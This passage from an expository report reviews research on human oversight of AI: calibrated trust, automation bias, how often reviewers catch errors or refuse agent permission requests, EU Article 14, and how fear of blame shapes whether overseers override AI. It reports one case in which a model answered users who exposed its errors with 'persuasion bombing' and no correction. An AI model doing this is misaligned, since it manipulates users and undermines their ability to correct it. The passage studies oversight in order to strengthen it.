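Even when an AI's confidence is accurate, it may not help people make better decisions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), confidence scores led people to accept the AI's recommendations more often when it was more certain. This was an appropriate change in trust, but their decisions did not improve, because the cases that the AI was unsure about were also hard for them. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), participants monitored a model that classified images. When it gave low confidence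 to images of a kind it had never learned to classify, they viewed how it worked more favorably but did worse at the task.

A different weakness of general warnings is that they can reduce trust in right and wrong answers alike. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a 400-person trial of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not help people accept good answers and reject bad ones. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

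### Apologies and arguments

Chatbots often apologize when a user points out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies for three chatbot errors: suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving, inventing a research citation, and giving the wrong time for a reservation. One apology was a plain "I'm sorry", one explained the cause of the error, and one expressed sympathy and regret.

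People generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favored the sympathetic one after the sexist career advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. The study measured which apology people liked, not whether any apology made their trust more accurate. Every apology also came with a successful correction, which real chatbots do not always provide.

An explanation could improve calibration if it helps the user predict when the error will happen again. Someone who learns that a chatbot confused two time zones knows to check the time of the next booking. A sympathetic apology contains no such information, so any trust it restores has little to do with the chatbot's reliability. An explanation can also mislead, because a chatbot may give a plausible but false account of its own mistake.

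A chatbot may also defend its mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose errors in a model's output. The model responded with what the researchers called "persuasion bombing" instead of a correction. If this works, users will trust the model more after finding a reason to doubt it.

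### Feedback and error rates

Learning the right answers seems to help people calibrate their trust more than anything the AI says about itself. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people who received feedback adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to match its reliability, while people without feedback kept relying on it heavily. By the final trials, the model still changed their minds 89% of the time when they had been unsure of their first answer and 44% when they had been confident.

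Even with feedback, people were slow to ignore bad advice completely. Their reliance fell to around chance only when they were already very confident in their own answer and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. They did not adjust in the same way to human advisers, and a helpful human persuaded them less often than a model with a mixed record. In Dietvorst's results, by contrast, seeing mistakes hurt confidence in the algorithm more than in the human.

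Feedback could also help people correct for an overconfident AI. *Learning to Trust* (2026) explains that they would have to compare the AI's stated confidence with its results over many interactions, and then adjust. If answers marked 90% are right 70% of the time, a user can learn to read 90% as 70%. But people often get no such feedback in everyday use. The firm with the deleted records might not have learned that its agent was bad at choosing files until somebody needed a deleted one.

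Without feedback, people have to rely on a general impression of how often AI is wrong. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often, and only 2% said it never does. Those who were very familiar with it had 2.64 times the odds of saying that mistakes were frequent. They may have learned this from experience, but people who found AI very useful were less likely to say that mistakes were frequent.

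A published error rate could replace such impressions with a number. Anthis and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the effect, because participants saw a summary of the tool's errors before they bid. To someone who cares only about average winnings, a chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents when the tool succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents when it succeeds half the time. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents. Participants bid more for the more reliable tool, but by 6 cents rather than 20, which looks like poor resolution. They also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and doubts about doing this well may explain some of the gap.

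An overall error rate also hides differences between tasks. If the office agent's maker truthfully reported that it makes mistakes 25% of the time, the manager would still expect it to succeed 75% of the time at both jobs. She would need a separate error rate for deletions to know that those are what she should check.

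## Whether overseers notice errors

With an error rate for deletions, the manager would know where to look, but she could still miss a mistake right in front of her. Experiments with automated systems, from flight simulators to coding agents, suggest that people miss many errors they could have caught, often while feeling sure they have missed nothing.

### Two ways to miss an error

Automation bias, or relying on an automated system without adequate checking, takes two forms. An error of commission is following the system when it is wrong, as when the office agent lists the client records as safe to delete and an employee approves the list without reading it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the agent is supposed to warn about files that have no backup but doesn't, so the employee doesn't check.

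Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both forms of automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simple flight simulator. Some students had only the gauges, while others also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes failed. When it gave no prompt, students who had the aid responded to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without it. When it gave a prompt that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

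Complacency is a related problem, in which someone monitors a system too little because it seems to be working. An overseer can be complacent for months without making a wrong decision if the system makes no mistakes. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to how people direct their attention. Complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Neither problem depends on algorithm appreciation, since even someone who dislikes algorithms may approve everything when tired.

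### Why people check reliable systems less

People who believe a system is capable have good reason to check it less. Suppose checking one of the office agent's jobs takes two minutes and always reveals any mistake, and catching a mistake saves an hour of repairs. If the agent gets one job in ten wrong, each check saves six minutes of repairs on average, so checking is worthwhile. If it gets one job in a hundred wrong, each check saves an average of only 36 seconds, and the manager would do better to stop checking.

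This reasoning fails when a mistake does far more harm than losing an hour, as when the job is deleting seven years of client records. The manager may not recognize such a job because it looks like all the harmless deletions before it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI who described this pattern. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work. Others, including one whose AI had cited a nonexistent article, realized only afterward that they had stopped paying attention.

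### The arithmetic of rare errors

As systems become more reliable, an overseer's objections also become less likely to be right. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs. The table shows how her flags change as the system improves while these rates stay the same.

| System's error rate | Errors | Errors caught | Good outputs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
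|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |

With the best system, about 50 of the overseer's 51 flags are false alarms. If she learns this, she will reasonably start to doubt her judgment, and her colleagues will have reason to back the system when she disagrees with it. For half of her flags to be right, she would have to cut her false alarms from 5% of good outputs to 0.08%.

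It may still be right for her to object. If a second look at each flag costs $20, checking all 51 costs about $1,000. That is well worth it if an undetected error costs $10,000, because the checks prevent an average loss of $8,000, but not if an error costs $500 and they prevent a loss of only $400. It therefore makes more sense to treat a flag on a very reliable system as a request for a second look than as a verdict, although an overseer who expects blame for false alarms may not raise one.

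The calculation assumes the reviewer's skill stays the same, which is optimistic. A system that has stopped making obvious mistakes may still make subtle ones, and a reviewer who almost never finds an error may look less closely.

### How many errors people catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how well people check AI suggestions one at a time. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants said whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models had made on the same task.

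Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors where the value came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a task rule, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. Spotting a broken rule requires understanding what the number should represent, which takes more thought than comparing two numbers.

People who oversee AI in ordinary jobs may well miss more errors than the participants did. Every screen asked participants whether the value was correct, and the AI was wrong in four of the seven tables that counted toward their scores. An overseer who sees one error in a thousand outputs isn't reminded in these ways to check for errors.

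A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes toward AI. Those who were more skeptical missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. Their readiness to reject values helped because more than half of the values were wrong. If errors were rare, it would mostly produce false alarms, so skeptics may not make better overseers of a reliable system.

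Code review is harder, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed visible tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

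Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first half of the experiment. They then saw how their first three solutions had performed, and fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second half. The feedback may have made them more careful, but they had also had more practice. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

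Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager might therefore learn more by asking reviewers what they checked than how sure they are.

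Time was an even better sign of whether participants had dealt with the hidden defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In the successful tasks, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps reading or thinking. However, some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

Incorrect advice from software leads clinicians into errors of commission, according to a systematic review reported in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). These errors depend on how the software presents its advice and how much effort clinicians put into verifying it.

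### Approving and interrupting agents

An AI agent may take dozens of steps in one job, and many agents ask for permission before each step that could do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

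Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage their own files, and people might be more careful when their files are at risk. The drop during sessions may partly reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, with a catch rate of 13.6%, there is little reason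 to consider step-by-step approval a strong safeguard.

Many users give up these approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

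Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to active monitoring. That is plausible, but part of the increase may simply result from the change in settings, because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Not every interruption means the user caught an error, either. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also did not follow a fixed group of people, so those who reached 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

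Users also review plans much more critically than single steps, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval compared with 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message sets off about ten actions on average.

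With fewer approvals, users therefore seem to oversee the agent differently, by reviewing its plan and interrupting when they see a problem. They probably lose little by giving up requests they approved by reflex. But nobody has shown that plan review and interruptions catch the errors that approvals miss, and some errors would get past both. For example, the office agent's plan to "delete outdated folders to free up space" looks sensible, and the deletion takes less than a second, which is too fast for the user to interrupt.

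*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, so not all those approvals can be taken as a sign of trust. The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31, the request told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These counts do not show how risky it is to turn approvals off, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

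### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and policing. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output too much.

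This duty does not apply yet because the EU postponed it in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including the three above. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

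The evidence so far suggests that awareness does little to help overseers notice errors. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and the programmers who missed hidden defects knew that the tests were incomplete. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

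*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions an effective overseer must meet: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, self-control (which tiredness can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 covers power and knowledge much more fully than tiredness and motivation.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person caught 80% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 96%. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because two people will often miss the same false matches.

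### What helps people notice

One remedy is to make overseers decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer, which reduced overreliance in research cited by *Trusting the Tool*. This suits a doctor reading a scan, who can form her own opinion first, but it works less well for agents. A programmer who has to write the code before seeing the agent's version gains nothing from using the agent.

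*Trusting the Tool* reviews research finding that explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a clearer display of how an agent answers questions by browsing the web. The display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people used both this display and the standard one to judge whether the agent's answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong.

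| | Standard display | Clearer display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the clearer display, but they were hardly more accurate and were more confident when they were wrong. The display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so its results are imprecise and it could have missed a real improvement in accuracy. In an earlier test by the same team, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

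In Beck's experiment, offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy. Half of the participants also had to correct any AI value they rejected. They let more errors through, apparently to avoid the extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, so the requirement changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number.

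Employers could also plant known errors among an AI's outputs, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. This is a good way to measure attention, and Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of this kind. It could also raise the share of a reviewer's flags that are right. In the example with one error in 1,000 outputs, 20 planted errors would raise that share from under 2% to about 25%, but her flags on the system's real outputs would be no more reliable than before.

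There is less evidence that planted errors make people more careful afterward. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong suggestions at the start, and this did not affect how well they checked the rest, though some participants may not have noticed those errors. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it needs replicating. If the effect is real, it wears off quickly, so employers would have to plant errors often.

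The last remedy is to give overseers less to check. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, 12 people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this frustrating and ineffective.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make oversight less safe. Using Anthropic's figures, suppose a reviewer would catch 17% of the dangerous commands she saw if she reviewed 50 requests a day, but only 5% if she reviewed 500. She would catch more with the shorter list as long as it included at least 30% of the dangerous commands. That depends on how well the software picks out risky actions, and no human checks the commands it leaves off. The model's results come from simulated reviewers, and the experiments described here did not randomly assign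 people to lighter and heavier workloads.

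## Whether overseers override the AI when they may be blamed

Suppose the employee who checks the office agent's work sees a folder called "old" on its deletion list and notices that a colleague opened the folder last month. She can take it off the list or let the agent delete it. Either choice could be a mistake, and her colleagues will judge her choice once they know how it turned out. If she expects them to judge one mistake more harshly than the other, she has a reason to avoid that mistake, whatever she believes about the folder.

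### Jurors and the missed brain bleed

Some radiologists already work with AI in this way. The software marks a scan as normal or abnormal, and the radiologist decides what to report. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, the psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two cases. In one, the radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist misses an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient later dies. The table shows approximate results for the brain-bleed case.

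| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and jurors learned its error rate | 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist was therefore about 17 points worse off after disagreeing with a correct AI than when not using AI, but only about 6 points better off after agreeing with a mistaken AI.

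The higher blame may be justified, because a correct flag suggests that the bleed was visible and gave the radiologist a reason to look again. In the Path Model's terms, the radiologist had more capacity to prevent the harm. But unlike the radiologist, the jurors knew that the flag was correct. If an AI raises many false alarms, dismissing one of its flags can be sensible even if it turns out badly. Bernstein suspects that people overlook this because they think AI "gets everything perfect", and jurors were indeed more sympathetic once they knew how often it was wrong.

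*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 people, tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. In its scenario, the AI correctly flags the bleed, but the radiologist reports that there is none. Doctors then give the patient a stroke drug that makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, with the AI's result already in hand. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the AI and then again with it.

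When the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist did two. The second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who did not use AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The extra reading nearly removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, even though the mistake and the harm to the patient were the same.

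Jurors may have seen the second reading as a sign of care. They may also have given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because only the radiologist who read the scan twice had looked at it without the AI. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledged that reading every scan twice takes longer. It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed as well.

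### How sure an overseer needs to be

Such differences in blame could affect an overseer's decision, as a little algebra shows. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong. Overriding the AI is a mistake if it is right, which has a chance of 1 − p, and following it is a mistake if it is wrong, which has a chance of p. Let B1 be the blame for mistakenly overriding the AI and B2 the blame for mistakenly following it.

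Expected blame for overriding = (1 − p) × B1

Expected blame for following = p × B2

Overriding brings less expected blame when (1 − p) × B1 is smaller than p × B2, which means when:

p > B1 / (B1 + B2)

If the two mistakes bring equal blame, the threshold is 50%, and an overseer who wants to avoid blame makes the same choice as one who only wants to be right. If B1 is 73 and B2 is 50, as in the first radiology experiment, the threshold is 73/123, or about 59%. An overseer who wants to avoid blame would then follow the AI even if they thought there was a 55% chance that it was wrong.

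By the same formula, a second reading should make overriding easier, because it reduces B1. If B1 falls from 73 to 53, the threshold drops to 51%. Publishing error rates could have the opposite effect. If it reduced B2 from 50 to 33 and left B1 at 73, the threshold would rise to 69%, because overseers would be blamed less for following a mistaken AI. Disclosure encourages overriding only if it reduces B1 by a larger proportion than B2.

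The 59% is an illustration, not an estimate of how radiologists behave. The share of jurors who find against a radiologist does not measure how much blame each juror assigns. The formula also leaves out the patient's welfare, any credit for catching an error and the option of asking a colleague. If the AI is very reliable, an overseer's doubts might never reach the threshold, even when the possible harm justifies a second look.

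A bigger problem is that both numbers measure blame for missed bleeds. The 73 applies when the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist dismisses it, and the 50 applies when the AI finds nothing and the radiologist agrees. A radiologist never chooses between those two mistakes on the same scan. Once the AI flags a bleed, the radiologist chooses between risking a missed bleed and risking a false alarm. The experiments did not measure blame for false alarms. Suppose a false alarm brings 10 points of blame, whatever the AI's result was.

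| AI's result | Blame for a mistaken override | Blame for mistakenly following | Override if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 73 (missed bleed) | 10 (false alarm) | 88% |
| No bleed | 10 (false alarm) | 50 (missed bleed) | 17% |

With these numbers, a radiologist who wanted to avoid blame would accept almost every flag but readily override the AI when it found nothing. Fear of blame would therefore lead to more reports of bleeding, but not necessarily to more agreement with the AI. Some of this caution would help patients, since a missed bleed can be catastrophic. But false alarms can also do harm, for example if a stroke patient goes without a drug they need. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree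 with AI and that patients face anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a more general model in which the two kinds of mistake can do different amounts of harm. Suppose wrongly jailing a defendant before trial does society 1 unit of harm and wrongly releasing one does 4. A judge who considers only these harms should release anyone whose chance of misconduct is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail, and the judge would personally suffer 5 more units of harm if they released the defendant and misconduct followed. The limit falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. The judge will now jail defendants whose risk is between 10% and 20%, even when they have considered the algorithm's information and believe releasing those defendants would be better for society.

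If judges are afraid to go against an algorithm's recommendation of jail, their own knowledge, such as how a defendant answered questions in court, has less influence than it should. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing the algorithm to recommend jail less often in that situation. It could also give no recommendation when it is unsure. This would withhold some information, but judges would be free to rely on their own knowledge when the algorithm's advice is least useful.

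### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Malpractice law favors standard care, so some legal scholars predicted that fear of liability would discourage doctors from following an AI that recommended something unusual. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 1,356 Americans. Participants read a story in which an AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The physician accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose instead, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

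In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the decision to juries.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
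|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

A physician who rejected an AI's recommendation of the standard dose went against both the AI and normal practice, so comparing physicians who gave the same dose helps isolate the AI's effect. In 2020, Americans rated the standard dose 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it than when the AI had recommended the other dose (5.77 against 4.55). The AI's support raised the rating of the unusual dose by the same amount (5.09 against 3.87). In the 2023 American sample, it raised each rating by 0.42 points. The effect may be smaller because people have become less impressed by AI, but the two teams also recruited their participants differently.

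These results contradict the legal prediction. Rejecting an unusual recommendation did not protect physicians, and in 2020 it left them slightly worse off than accepting it. As in the radiology experiments, it was safer to make a mistake with the AI than against it, though the effect was less consistent in Germany. There, the AI's support clearly helped among physicians only when the doctor gave the unusual dose, and it helped among the public only when the doctor gave the standard one.

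### When agreement gives no protection

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then kills a pedestrian while drunk. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge first gets advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows it or goes against it.

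In two representative American samples, people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's advice slightly more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale. For a judge who rejected the advice, the increase was 6% of the scale. The two increases did not differ significantly from each other, and blame did not depend significantly on whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. In a third sample, of 1,423 people, neither increase was significant. If people blame a judge equally for following wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice, the override threshold is 50%, so fear of blame gives the judge no reason to defer.

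When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, people who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than people who trusted experts least. Some participants also seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm was neglecting a duty to decide independently. Ozer and colleagues found that this belief statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the effect that agreeing with the algorithm had on blame, but they caution that the result is not very robust.

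People may treat radiologists and judges differently because their mistakes are different, though neither team tested this explanation. A bleed is either on the scan or not, so the AI's correct flag suggests that the radiologist missed something visible. Nobody could have known that the driver would kill someone, and people expect judges to use discretion.

### What people do when others are watching

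Mock jurors' opinions matter to oversight only if overseers expect to be blamed and change their decisions because of it. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if they departed from an AI's recommendation. But one thought that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if a patient died. According to the review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, most physicians say they would rely on their own or a colleague's judgment if an AI disagreed with them.

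In practice, overseers may defer to the AI more than they say. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. The radiologists had no AI the first time. In later sessions, they saw results supposedly from an AI, which the researchers had written with 12 deliberate mistakes. The researchers told them before one session that the AI's results would be kept on file, and before another that the results would be deleted.

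| Radiologists' errors on cases where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed a cancer | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Radiologists followed the AI's false alarms 5.5 percentage points more often when they believed there would be a record of their disagreement. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms but not for missed cancers. The result is fragile because the analysis included only five radiologists and eight false alarms, so the difference amounts to about two readings out of 40. Even when the radiologists expected no record, the AI's mistakes affected their readings much more than the prospect of a record did, so fear of a record cannot explain most of the AI's influence. That fear could be stronger in a hospital, where a patient might actually sue.

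*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky. An algorithm rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and judges could already hear these ratings by phone. In June 2011, a new law also recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The ratings stayed the same, so any effect of the recommendation must have come from something other than new information about risk.

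Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The estimate accounts for the law also forcing some judges to start considering the ratings. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges cover, since they could point to the law if a defendant they released committed a crime. The court records don't include judges' reasons, however, and some judges may have wanted to comply with the legislature. Still, judges may act on the blame they expect even if, as Ozer's results suggest, the public would not excuse them.

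Scrutiny can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual rate soon afterward. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra deference did not seem to improve the judges' decisions.

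Research on tennis has precisely measured how people choose between mistakes, although in tennis the machine checks the humans. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied officials before and after players gained the right to challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball. When Hawk-Eye reverses a call of "in" during a rally, the point is over. But a call of "out" stops play, so if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start an argument.

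Once players could challenge calls, officials less often made the more awkward mistake of wrongly calling a ball "out". Such calls fell by 4.1 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, while wrong calls of "in" rose by 8.6 points for balls up to 20 mm outside it. The officials' overall accuracy within 100 mm of the line did not get worse.

People who worry about how they look to others can turn against an AI's advice, because always following it may make them seem lazy or unnecessary. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), David Almog had participants classify images over 50 rounds with AI recommendations. According to the tennis paper's summary, such concerns can lead people to disregard the AI even when nobody's opinion of them affects their pay. Overseers who fear blame may therefore choose whatever they find easiest to defend, whether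 that is the AI's recommendation, the cautious option or their own judgment.

### Overseers with only one option

An overseer can override an AI only if there is something else to choose. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options affects overseers' own sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants each watched ten videos of a delivery drone that got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather. After each one, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen showed six actions, but a simulated AI could block some as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. The AI never blocked the right action in the first nine flights, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

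People with only one action available felt less morally responsible for a crash than people with more. They also felt they had done less to cause it and had understood the situation less well. People with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Participants rated the developer's responsibility about the same however many actions they had, so those who felt less responsible did not clearly shift responsibility to the company.

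Restricting people to one action was also the only restriction that made their decisions significantly more accurate. In this experiment, overseers crashed less when they lost the real choice that went along with feeling responsible.

On the last flight, nobody could have saved the drone, yet people who had a choice of actions felt more responsible than those who did not. Their answers may partly reflect earlier crashes that they could have avoided. People may also feel responsible because they appear to have a choice, even if they cannot prevent the harm.

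Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this with pseudo-choices, which make it look as if a person is deciding but give them no useful alternative. For example, a system might offer one sensible action and one that obviously would not work. The experiment did not test such a menu, because the AI always blocked the least suitable actions first, but it provides some evidence that overseers recognize an empty choice. All participants could reject every action, which would not have helped the drone, and they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Even with this option, participants left with one action felt less responsible than the rest.

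People who judge the overseer later may not notice that she had little real choice. Suppose the office agent lets the employee choose only "Approve" or "Cancel", and canceling leaves the firm with a full drive and no other way to clear it. If the client records disappear, the log will show that she approved the deletion. She could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she hardly controlled.

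### Whether the law should require an overseer

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that, according to the evidence, people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them. Requiring an overseer can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public that a flawed system is safe and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when the system causes harm. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its oversight plan works, and that the public review the plan before the agency can go ahead.

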